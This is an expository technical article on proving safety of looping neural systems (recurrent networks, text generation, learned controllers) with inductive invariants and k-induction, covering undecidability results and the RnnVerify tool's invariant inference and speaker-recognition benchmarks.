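# Inductive invariants for recurrent networks, text generation and learned controllers in a loop

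## Loops, inductive invariants and k-induction

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every state in which a system can start and from which no single step leads out. The system therefore stays inside the set for as long as it runs, and if the set contains no bad state, the system never reaches one. Programmers have reasoned about loops in this way since the 1960s, and the same reasoning applies to a neural network that runs in a loop. A recurrent network processes speech piece by piece, a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a learned controller sends a car or an aircraft a new command many times a second. None of these loops has a natural last step, so a proof about the first hundred steps does not cover the later ones, whereas an invariant, if one can be found, covers every step.

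### Why a feedforward network needs no invariant

A feedforward network is a fixed stack of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes each layer as a function that takes a vector x to f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets and f an activation function. A common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately. The network is the composition of its layers. Evaluation runs each layer once and then stops, so only a fixed number of additions, multiplications and maxima lie between input and output, and one can write them all down in a single formula. For a ReLU neuron with output y, Bollig introduces a variable z for the weighted sum and adds the condition

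(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The conjunction of these conditions over all neurons describes the whole network in linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide whether any sentence is true. This doesn't require induction because no part of the computation repeats.

A network verifier is a program that answers such questions. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give the usual form of the question as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q describes the outputs the user wants to rule out. The verifier decides whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds. SAT comes with an input that breaks the property. In the paper's example, the network computes ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), and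 the user wants to show that the output stays below 20 whenever x ≤ 5. The query therefore looks for an x ≤ 5 with an output of at least 20, and the verifier can return x = −10, for which the output is 20.

The problem is decidable, but it is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with linear conditions. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons, since each ReLU can double the number of cases. Many verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can give and possibly others. If this set contains no bad output, that proves the network cannot give one, but a bad output in the set may be spurious, meaning that the network never gives it.

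### Three loops

In a recurrent network, the loop runs through the hidden state, the numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one hidden neuron h, which starts at 0 and follows the rule h' = ReLU(h + x), where x is the new input and h' is the value of h after the step. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the hidden values 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Each value depends on all the inputs so far, and the same rule applies to sequences of any length.

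A language model generates text in a loop. At each step it receives a prefix, the tokens it has read and written so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Each run is a finite computation, but the loop ends only when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches the operator's length limit. The loop's state is the text itself, which grows with every step.

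A controller can be a feedforward network with no memory and still operate in a loop, because the plant, the physical or simulated system it acts on, has a state. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated model racing car. The car's state consists of two numbers for position, one for speed and one for heading. The network receives 1,081 distance readings from a laser scanner and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. Controller and plant form a closed loop because the car's movement changes the readings the network receives the next time it runs.

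The obvious way to remove a loop is to unroll it, copying the loop body once per time step and feeding the memory of each copy into the next. An ordinary verifier can then check the resulting feedforward network. Jacoby and colleagues calculate that unrolling adds (t − 1)·n neurons for a recurrent network with n memory units and t steps, and they note that real applications can run for hundreds of steps. Because verification takes exponential time in the worst case, the method only works for small networks and short inputs. Ivanov and colleagues point out that error also accumulates in a closed loop. Tools for physical dynamics over-approximate the set of possible states at each step and start the next step from that set, so the error grows until the computed set touches a wall that the real car never comes near. Even with unlimited computing power, an unrolled proof covers only the number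 of steps in the unrolling, called its horizon.

### What a proof for all time consists of

A transition system consists of a set of states, a condition I(s) that picks out the initial states, and a relation T(s, s') that holds when s' can follow s. A state can have several successors. For a recurrent network, T(h, h') holds if some permitted input takes the hidden state h to h', so a statement about all paths covers all sequences of permitted inputs. A state is reachable if some path from an initial state ends in it.

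A safety property is a claim that no bad state is ever reachable, and a liveness property is a claim that something wanted eventually happens. Bourke (2023), in the lecture slides *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems*, illustrates the two with a heater. The claim that the temperature always stays below 101 is a safety property. The claim that it eventually exceeds 10 once the heat is on is a liveness property, and no finite recording can refute it, since the temperature might still rise later. Adding "within 5 minutes" turns this second claim into a safety property, because a recording in which the temperature stays at or below 10 for those 5 minutes refutes it.

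Write P(s) for "s is not a bad state". A set Inv is an inductive invariant that proves P if three formulas hold for all states s and s':

- Start: I(s) ⇒ Inv(s)
- Step: Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s') ⇒ Inv(s')
- Safe: Inv(s) ⇒ P(s)

The three formulas require that the system starts inside the set Inv (Start), that no transition leaves Inv (Step), and that Inv contains no bad states (Safe). Each formula involves at most one transition, so if that transition consists of a feedforward network and some linear arithmetic, a network verifier can check all three without unrolling. The conclusion still covers runs of every length. To check Step, the user negates it and searches for a state inside Inv with a successor outside, and an UNSAT result means that Step holds.

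If the verifier returns SAT instead, it has found a counterexample to induction, which is a state inside the candidate set from which one step leads outside. This shows that the candidate is not inductive, but the property may still be true, because the system may be unable to reach that state. As Bourke's slides put it, "Not all invariants are inductive invariants." The standard remedy is strengthening, which means finding a further fact R such that P ∧ R is inductive even though P alone is not. Step may then assume R about the state before the transition but must also establish R about the state after it, so a badly chosen R only shifts the difficulty to proving R.

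### Where loop invariants come from

In *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, Apt and Olderog (2019) trace the idea to Alan Turing's 1949 talk in Cambridge. Turing attached assertions to a routine for computing factorials so that a reader could check each one separately, and used a quantity that decreases with every step to show that the routine ends. He did not state an invariant for either of the routine's two loops.

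Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, gave the general method and credited the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn. Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and required that, for every command, if the proposition at the entrance is true, the one at the exit is true afterward. Induction on the number of commands executed then gives the result for the whole program. Floyd observed that the programmer only has to supply propositions for the entrances and for one arrow in each innermost loop, and a machine can work out the rest. Code without loops, such as a feedforward network, needs only a statement of what it should do. The paper also contains an early form of the counterexample to induction, a choice of values that makes the proposition at a command's entrance true and the one at its exit false.

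Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text. His rule for loops has the form

if P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P.

The notation P {S} Q means that if P is true before S runs, Q is true when S finishes. If the loop body S preserves P whenever the loop condition B holds, then P is still true after any number of passes, and B is false when the loop ends. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q. For 17 divided by 5, (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 each time.

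Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. In the division program, if y = 0, the loop runs forever even though the invariant holds on every pass. To prove termination, Floyd, like Turing before him, used a quantity that decreases at each step and cannot decrease indefinitely. In the division program, the remainder r is such a quantity when y is at least 1. Invariants are usually used to prove safety, and proving liveness also requires a measure of progress.

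### k-induction

Strengthening an invariant requires insight, and k-induction replaces part of that insight with computation by letting the proof assume several good states in a row instead of one. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) published it as a method for digital circuits in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. Sheeran recalls in a later set of slides, *SAT-based verification*, that Stålmarck invented the basic method while listening to a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs of circuits.

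For a chosen k the user proves two formulas, for all states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ:

- Base: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)
- k-Step: P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

Base means that the first k states of every run are good, and k-Step means that any k consecutive good states lead to another good one. (Sheeran and colleagues assume that every state has a successor, so every run is long enough for Base to cover.) With k = 1 this is ordinary induction with P itself as the candidate. A larger k makes k-Step easier to prove, since it assumes more, but requires unrolling the transition k times. A violation of Base is a real run from an initial state to a bad one, but a violation of k-Step, which is k good states followed by a bad one, may start in a state the system never reaches.

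Sheeran and colleagues demonstrate this on a ring counter, a three-bit circuit in which a single 1 circulates. Ordinary induction proves that exactly one bit is 1 at any time, because the states with this property are precisely the reachable ones. The claim that the third bit is always 0 is false. It holds in the first two states, but Base reveals the violation at k = 3 with the run (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1).

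They also used the method on circuits from the chip maker Xilinx, to show that two descriptions of the same counter always give the same output. They count depth from zero, so their depth 0 is k = 1. A 64-bit counter needed k = 1 and took about one second. For an 11-bit counter whose result passes through one, two or three extra registers, k rose to 3, 7 and 11 and the time to 46, 283 and 526 seconds. They remark that the length of the longest chain of delay elements is usually a lower bound on the number of iterations needed. Running time does not depend only on k, since an 11-bit counter that could load a new value at any tick took 2,938 seconds at k = 1.

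### A controller whose command arrives one step late

A delay of one step is enough to show all of this on a neural controller. Let x be a position and y a command that takes effect one step after the controller issues it. The state is the pair (x, y), and the transition is

x' = y,  y' = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x).

The formula for y' is a network with two hidden neurons. Only the second ReLU is active for positive x, and only the first for negative x. In both cases y' = −x/2, so the controller steers back towards zero. Both x and y start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The property to prove is |x| ≤ 1 at every step.

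The property is true. From (1, 1) the system goes to (1, −0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and in general the position changes sign and halves every two steps. Ordinary induction still fails to prove the property, because the condition |x| ≤ 1 contains no information about y. The query for Step is satisfied by any state with |x| ≤ 1 whose successor has |x'| > 1. One such state is x = 0, y = 5, where a command of 5 is already on its way and the next state is (5, 0). No run from the initial states reaches (0, 5), since the first command lies in [−1, 1] and every later one is −x/2.

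The proof succeeds with k = 2. For Base, |x₀| ≤ 1 holds by assumption, and x₁ = y₀ lies in [−1, 1] because y₀ does. For k-Step, if the first two of any three consecutive states are good, then |x₀| ≤ 1, so x₂ = y₁ = −x₀/2 satisfies |x₂| ≤ 0.5. The state (0, 5) no longer makes the step fail. Its only possible predecessor, (−10, 0), violates the property, so (0, 5) cannot be the second of two consecutive good states.

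Strengthening the candidate with |y| ≤ 1 also works. The candidate becomes the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. Start holds because the square is exactly the set of initial states. Step holds because |x'| = |y| ≤ 1 and |y'| = |x|/2 ≤ 0.5. Safe is immediate. A network verifier would check Step with four queries over the square, one each for x' > 1, x' < −1, y' > 1 and y' < −1, and all four would return UNSAT.

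The two proofs are closely related. Whenever a property is k-inductive, the states from which it holds now and for the next k − 1 steps, whatever path the system takes, form an ordinary inductive invariant. Here k = 2, and requiring x to be good now and after one step means |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, which is the same square as before. With k-induction, nobody had to supply the missing fact about y, but the proof needed a second copy of the transition. Adding copies is trivial for two neurons and much less so for a large network and a long delay.

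### Where a larger k does not help

In a system with a single real variable x that starts at 0 and doubles at each step, x' = 2x, the property x ≤ 1 is true because x stays at 0. Yet k-induction cannot prove it for any k. The induction step fails on the path that starts at the unreachable state 1.5/2ᵏ. The first k states, ending at 0.75, all satisfy x ≤ 1, but the next state is 1.5. For k = 3, the path is 0.1875, 0.375, 0.75, 1.5. Raising k excludes this path, but the induction step then fails on another that starts closer to 0.

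The set x ≤ 0, however, proves the property. It contains the starting state, doubling any number in it gives another number in it, and all its numbers are at most 1. The equivalence from the last example explains why k-induction misses this set. The states that stay good for k steps are those with x ≤ 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. As k grows, these sets shrink towards x ≤ 0 but never equal it, and none of them is inductive, because doubling the largest element of each gives a number outside it.

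Sheeran and colleagues knew that plain k-induction is incomplete, and they fixed this for finite machines, where the incompleteness comes from unreachable cycles. If a circuit has a cycle of good states that it never enters, and one of those states also has a transition to a bad state, a path can go round the cycle any number of times before leaving it, so the induction step fails for every k. They therefore required all states on the path to be different, which adds roughly n² inequalities for a path of length n. Because a finite machine has only finitely many states, such paths have a maximum length, and some k either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

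Over the real numbers this repair doesn't help, because the states 1.5/2ᵏ, 1.5/2ᵏ⁻¹, …, 0.75 are already all different. The same problem arises with unbounded integers. An exercise in Bourke's slides has x' = x + 1 and y' = y + x, with both variables starting at 1 and the property y ≥ 1. A sequence of states that begins with x far below zero and y large can pass through any number of good states before y drops below 1, and x is different in each of them. Adding x ≥ 0 to the property makes it inductive. Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so a verifier that modelled 64-bit floating-point arithmetic exactly would eventually prove the doubling example by k-induction. It would need a k of more than a thousand, since the smallest positive number in that format takes 1,074 doublings to reach 1.

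A neural controller or a recurrent network has the same problem whenever states in some region it never visits drift slowly towards the bad states. Somebody then has to supply the invariant or search for it. That search is undecidable in general, so tools usually restrict it to a template, a fixed form with a few free numbers. For the doubling system, the template x ≤ c would be enough, but only with c = 0, because c must be at least 0 for the set to contain the start and at most 0 for doubling to stay inside the set.

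## Why no method finds an invariant for every network

No algorithm can find an invariant for every safe network, although the invariant x ≤ 0 for the doubling system was easy to find by hand. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer can simulate any Turing machine if each output becomes the next input. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, then follows a fixed table to write a new one, move one cell left or right and change its state. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. If the bad states of the network are those in which the simulated machine has halted, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it is safe.

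### Storing a tape in a number

The network's state is four numbers between 0 and 1, and one step takes the state x to N(x), where N is an ordinary feedforward network. This is a recurrent network that receives no input after its starting state. The tape has no fixed length, so the simulation has to store each half of it in a single number.

Binary notation doesn't work for this. The binary numbers 0.0111… and 0.1 are equal, so two different tapes would share one number. The first bit also jumps from 0 to 1 at the value one half, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump. The solution, which Bournez and colleagues trace to a 1991 paper by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, is to write the tape in base 4 using only the digits 1 (for bit 0) and 3 (for bit 1). Numbers that begin with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The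 function

lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

equals 1 on the lower interval and 3 on the upper one, and it climbs from one value to the other in the gap, where no valid tape lies.

For example, the bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Then lead(x) = 3, and 4x − lead(x) = 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the remaining bits 01. The network puts a digit a back in front by computing (a + x)/4. The first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest symbol first, and the second holds the machine's state followed by the tape from the head onward. Each step therefore uses only the leading digits, and moving the head takes a digit off one number and puts it on the other. The third coordinate is working space.

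### Inputs that do not encode a tape

Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. However, in the version where the input is in the initial state, their construction only works for starting points that encode a tape exactly, and these points form a fractal set of zero volume. A verification query covers a convex region such as a box, because users want to know what happens for every input within some distance of a given one. Almost every point in a box encodes no tape. From such a point, the network still runs and might reach the bad region for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine, in which case the answer to the query would not show whether the machine halts.

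No network can correct invalid encodings beforehand either. A box is connected, so a continuous function maps it to a connected set. The set of valid encodings has no connected part larger than a single point, so any continuous function from the box into that set sends the whole box to one point.

Bournez and colleagues use the fourth coordinate to detect invalid inputs instead. Before each simulation step, the network computes an error that is zero if the leading digits are 1 or 3 and the state is valid, and positive otherwise. It then replaces the fourth coordinate with the larger of its old value and this error, so a positive value never returns to zero. The bad region includes only points whose fourth coordinate is zero.

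For the starting point 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, the error is zero at every step. For the starting point 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, the leading digit is 0 and the error is 1/2, so the fourth coordinate rises to 1/2 in the first step and the run can never count as reaching the bad region. The network checks one digit per step, when the simulated head reaches it. It does not detect invalid digits that the head never reaches, but these do not affect the result, because replacing them with 1s would give a valid tape and the same sequence of machine states.

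### The cost of a time bound

The difficulty of the reachability question depends on whether it includes a time limit T and how T is written. If T is in unary, as a row of T strokes, the question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a starting point from which the network reaches the bad region within T steps. Unary notation makes the length of the question grow with the number of steps, much as unrolling does.

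If T is written in binary, the question becomes NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates and checks. Twenty binary digits can express a limit of one million steps, and each further digit doubles the largest limit that can be written. NEXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, while for NP-complete problems this is still an open question.

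Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a network ever reaches a bad state, even if the starting region is a single point. A simulation will eventually show a bad state if the network reaches one, but if the network is safe, the simulation keeps running, and no general procedure can confirm that it will do so forever.

Estimating the worst output to within any error below 1/4 is as hard as finding it exactly in all three cases. For smooth activations such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that tolerates small errors is NP-complete at width 6 with a unary limit. They leave the binary case open.

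These are worst-case results about networks built to behave like computers, and they don't rule out a proof for any particular trained network. The construction also depends on expansion. Each tape move multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏ·ε after k moves. A network whose steps never increase the distance between two states cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder cases don't apply to such networks, but they have not proved it. They also list trained networks as an open problem, along with softmax and attention, which are components of transformers.

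### Every safe system has an invariant

Every safe network has an inductive invariant, despite undecidability. Monniaux (2017) points out in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* that the set of reachable states of a safe system is itself an inductive invariant. But this set is usually very complicated, and a proof needs an invariant that someone can write down and check.

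Some safe networks have no invariant in any of the usual forms. Suppose that every safe network had an invariant made of finitely many polyhedra, which are regions bounded by flat faces. An algorithm could then alternate between simulating the network for one more step to look for a bad state and testing the next candidate on a list of all finite unions of polyhedra with rational coefficients. A solver can check Start, Step and Safe for each candidate using linear arithmetic. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide whether any network is safe, and therefore whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The same argument applies to every form of invariant whose candidates a program can list and check.

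### The reply from finite precision

On a real computer the network has only finitely many states, so the theorem doesn't apply. The simulated tape is also limited, because a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 tape symbols.

Finite precision makes safety decidable in principle. Four 64-bit numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so a run of 2²⁵⁶ steps must have repeated a state, and it cycles from then on. A checker only has to simulate the run and count the steps. This takes very little memory, but 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷, and at a billion billion steps per second the count would take more than 10⁵¹ years. A hidden state of 128 numbers with 32 bits each has about 10¹²³³ combinations. A list of the finite machine's reachable states is always an invariant, but it can contain just as many states. In practice, a proof still needs a compact invariant,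 and finite precision doesn't supply one.

### A system for which no box works

Whether a compact invariant exists can depend entirely on the template, even for a very simple system. Let each step rotate the plane by 45° about the origin and shrink it by a factor of 0.95. In coordinates, with 0.95/√2 ≈ 0.672,

x' = 0.672·(x − y),  y' = 0.672·(x + y).

A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The system starts anywhere in the box [−1, 1]², and the property to prove is that both coordinates stay between −1.5 and 1.5. The property is true but not inductive by itself, because the point (1.5, 1.5) satisfies it but moves to (0, 2.02), which does not.

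The simplest template is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose a box of width a and height b is inductive. Over this box, x − y and x + y each vary by a + b, so x' and y' each vary by 0.672(a + b). For the image to fit inside the box, this amount must be at most a and at most b. Adding the two conditions gives 1.34(a + b) ≤ a + b, which is false unless a and b are both zero. The only bounded inductive box is therefore the origin, which doesn't contain the start. A tool that keeps enlarging its box to cover the next step would go from a half-width of 1 to 1.34 and then to 1.80, although no coordinate in any real run exceeds 1.35.

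Every disc around the origin is inductive, because rotation preserves the distance from the origin and shrinking reduces it. The disc of radius √2 ≈ 1.414 reaches the corners of the starting box, so it contains every initial state. Its points have coordinates of at most 1.414, below 1.5, which proves the property. Each step brings the state at least 5% closer to the origin, so the disc remains invariant even if every step adds a rounding error of up to 0.07.

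Many verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't use a disc, whose boundary is quadratic. An octagon also works here, and k-induction with k = 2 finds it without being given a shape. Two steps rotate the plane by 90° and shrink it by a factor of 0.9025, so if both coordinates are within 1.5 now, they are within 1.36 two steps later. The states that are good now and after one step form the octagon defined by |x| ≤ 1.5, |y| ≤ 1.5, |x − y| ≤ 2.23 and |x + y| ≤ 2.23.

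For other angles, the number of sides needed depends on how fast the system shrinks. A regular polygon with n sides contains a disc whose radius is cos(π/n) times the distance to its corners. If the shrinking factor is at most cos(π/n), the polygon is inductive for every angle of rotation. Ten sides are enough for a factor of 0.95, but a factor of 0.999 requires 71 by this argument. If the system doesn't shrink at all, there may be no useful polygonal invariant. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) gives a rotation that never returns a point to where it started. The only finite union of polyhedra that contains the start and is inductive for this rotation is the whole plane, although the unit circle is also an invariant.

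### Deciding whether an invariant of a given form exists

If the template is fixed, and the system and template use only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, an algorithm can always decide whether a suitable invariant exists. For example, a box in the plane has four free numbers, and the conditions Start, Step and Safe turn into a formula about them. A procedure called quantifier elimination then decides whether any values satisfy the formula. Monniaux notes that this also covers polyhedra of any shape, as long as the number of faces is limited. But he remarks in a later paper that quantifier elimination does not scale. Even for linear systems with fixed face directions, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

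When the number of faces has no limit, the problem is undecidable. In 2017 Monniaux could prove this only for programs that test a quadratic condition. Fijalkow and colleagues then proved it for finite unions of polyhedra and programs that choose between two linear maps at each step. They also found an algorithm for programs with a single linear map, provided that the invariant includes its own boundary. In *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022), Monniaux wrote that his attempts at a proof for single polyhedra and purely linear programs had failed. He succeeded in September 2026 with *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, whose proof needs only six numerical variables.

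The proof uses a program that simulates a simple computer and keeps a step counter t and a second number y = t(t + 1)/2, so the points (t, y) lie on a parabola. The program would enter a bad state from any point below the parabola, but it never reaches one, so it is safe whatever the simulated computer does. If the computer halts, the run has finitely many points, and a polyhedron can enclose them without including any point below the curve. If it runs forever, any polyhedron that contains all the points must extend forever in some direction in which t grows. Along a straight line in that direction, y grows only in proportion to t, while the parabola rises with the square of t, so the polyhedron eventually includes points below the curve. A polyhedral invariant therefore exists exactly when the computer halts. The 2017 version used a quadratic test to check whether a point was on the parabola.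 The new program instead repeatedly moves a copy of the point from (t, y) to (t − 1, y − t) and checks whether y is negative when t reaches 0, which requires only linear tests.

Monniaux's theorem is about programs that can branch abruptly on a condition. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so the theorem doesn't automatically extend to networks. Results for other kinds of invariant are similar. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) proves that inferring invariants built from linear conditions on integers is undecidable. *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues, 2016) shows that the problem is decidable for some infinite families of logical formulas, with applications to linked lists and distributed protocols. It also shows that the problem becomes undecidable without the restrictions on those families.

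Monniaux points out that in the polyhedral case, a program can still list all candidates and check them one by one. This search eventually finds a suitable polyhedron if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and no general method can determine when the user should stop and try a different template.

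## Inferring invariants for a speaker-recognition network

Jacoby and colleagues' tool, RnnVerify, fixes its invariant template in advance. It bounds each memory unit of a recurrent network by a linear function of time and searches only for the slope. It seems to have been the first tool to infer invariants for a recurrent network in order to avoid unrolling it. The networks it was tested on identify a speaker from a voice sample. These networks don't control a plant, so only the hidden state carries over from one step to the next.

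### Unrolling a recurrent network

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that RnnVerify replaced and implemented it in a tool called RNSVerify. The paper gives two ways to unroll a network for n steps, both of which take all n inputs at once. "Input on Start" multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer, then passes each result along unchanged until the layer for its time step uses it. "Input on Demand" passes the raw inputs along and applies the weights to each one only at the layer that uses it.

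Their illustration has four steps, two inputs per step and three hidden units. Its hidden layers have 12, 9, 6 and 3 nodes under the first construction and 9, 7, 5 and 3 under the second. Only three nodes in each layer perform the recurrent network's computation, and the rest hold inputs for later steps. The total number of nodes that perform the computation therefore grows in proportion to n, while the total number that hold inputs grows with n².

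Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions give the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length n, so any counterexample in the unrolled network is also a counterexample for the recurrent one. They then translate the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on which of its two cases applies. Three hidden units allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of cases over 4 steps and 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸, over 20 steps. A solver can usually skip most of these combinations, but it isn't guaranteed to.

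### Time as an input

RnnVerify also produces a feedforward network, but with a single copy of the loop body. The user supplies the recurrent network, a condition on the input at each step, a description of the bad outputs and a maximum number of steps T. The tool then changes the network in three ways:

1. It replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input, so the verifier can choose the memory's value freely.
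2. It adds one more input, t, for the current time step.
3. It requires that 1 ≤ t ≤ T and that the memory values satisfy a candidate invariant, which bounds them in terms of t.

Jacoby and colleagues call the result a snapshot network because it represents the recurrent network at a single moment. It has one more neuron than the original, however large T is.

The tool sends two queries about this network to Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks. The first checks the invariant by assuming that the memory is within its bounds at time t and looking for a permitted input that takes it outside the bounds for time t + 1. The second checks the property by looking for a time, a memory value within the bounds and a permitted input that together give a bad output. These queries check the conditions Step and Safe for a state made up of the memory and the time. Start needs no query because the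 memory begins at 0.

If both queries return UNSAT, the property holds for all T steps. If the first returns SAT, the bounds are too tight to be inductive. If only the second returns SAT, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose.

The paper's toy network is the single neuron m' = ReLU(m + x) described earlier. Its input x is between −3 and 3, and its output at each step is the new value m'. The goal is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps, and the candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1).

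- Start: at t = 1, the memory is 0 and the bound is also 0.
- Step: if m ≤ 3(t − 1), the new memory is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for time t + 1.
- Safe: up to t = 5, the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

In this case the bound is exact, since an input of 3 at every step gives the outputs 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15.

### Searching for the slope

For one memory unit, RnnVerify finds the slope by binary search. It starts with a wide range and tries the midpoint. If that slope is not inductive, it searches the upper half. If the slope is inductive but too loose to prove the property, it searches the lower half.

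On the toy network, with a starting range from −16 to 16, the search tries slopes of 0, 8, 4, 2 and 3. Slopes 0 and 2 are not inductive, because a first input of 3 takes the memory to 3. Slopes 8 and 4 are inductive but allow outputs of 35 and 19 at the fifth step. Slope 3 passes both queries, as would any slope of at least 3 and below 3.25. If the range becomes very small without a proof, the tool stops. The property may then be false, or it may need an invariant that is not a straight line. Jacoby and colleagues chose straight lines mainly because most network verifiers accept linear conditions.

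If the network has several memory units, each in its own layer, the tool can bound them in order from the first layer to the last, using each bound to prove the next. The paper's appendix gives an example in which a second unit adds up the outputs of the toy unit. Over five steps these outputs are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so their sum is at most 45. The appendix derives the bound 9(t − 1) for the second unit's memory and uses it to show that the sum stays below 60.

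The bound is true but not inductive. At t = 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first unit can add 12. The total of 39 exceeds the 36 allowed at t = 5, although the real sum then is at most 30. The tool's first query would therefore reject this bound. The smallest slope that passes for all five steps is 15, which allows a sum of 75 at the fifth step and is too loose to prove the property. The sum grows with the square of time, so a straight line fits it badly.

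Units in the same layer are harder to handle, because each one's next value depends on all the others. In an example adapted from the paper, two units follow the rules

a' = ReLU(a + b − x),  b' = ReLU(−a + b + x),

with x again between −3 and 3 and a limit of three steps. Suppose the first candidate is a ≤ 8(t − 1) and b ≤ 0. The bound on a passes, because 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on b fails, because an input of 3 takes b to 3 in the first step. Changing it to b ≤ 3(t − 1) makes it inductive. But a can now reach 8(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 25 at t = 3, while its own bound allows only 24. The slope for a must therefore rise to 9. For ten steps it would have to be 30, so no single slope works for every horizon.

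RnnVerify finds all the slopes of a layer together by solving a mixed-integer program. The program requires every unit's next value to stay within its bound for every t up to T. The solver makes the bounds as narrow as possible by minimising the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones. It either returns slopes that form an inductive invariant or reports that none exist. For the two units above, it would return 9 and 3. If the second query shows that the bounds are too loose for the property, the tool adds constraints that force tighter slopes and solves again. The programs grow with T, but each covers a single layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving them was never the bottleneck.

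### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks on VCTK, a collection of recorded English speech. Each network has about 220 neurons: 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units, five ordinary layers of 32 neurons, and 20 outputs, one for each speaker. They picked 25 random inputs and presented each one unchanged at every step.

The property is a form of adversarial robustness. An attacker may change each of the 40 numbers by up to 0.01 at every step, and the speaker who ranked second must not overtake the one who ranked first. Testing six networks on 25 inputs each, for every number of steps from 2 to 20, gives 2,850 queries. Apart from the attacker's changes, each input stays the same at every step, which makes the test easier than one on real speech. A proof shows only that the runner-up can't overtake the top speaker, so one of the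 other 18 speakers still might.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 properties (67%). The other 931 results are inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the proof may need a better invariant. The median time was 5.39 seconds, the mean 48.67 seconds and the maximum 5,701 seconds (about 95 minutes). Marabou's checks of the invariants took 85% of the running time.

The success rate depended heavily on the number of memory units:

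| Memory units | Proved at 2 steps | Proved at 20 steps | Proved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 2, then 2 in a second layer | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 4 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 336 of 475 |
| 4, then 2 in a second layer | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 329 of 475 |
| 4, then 4 in a second layer | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 240 of 475 |
| 8 | 25 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 64 of 475 |

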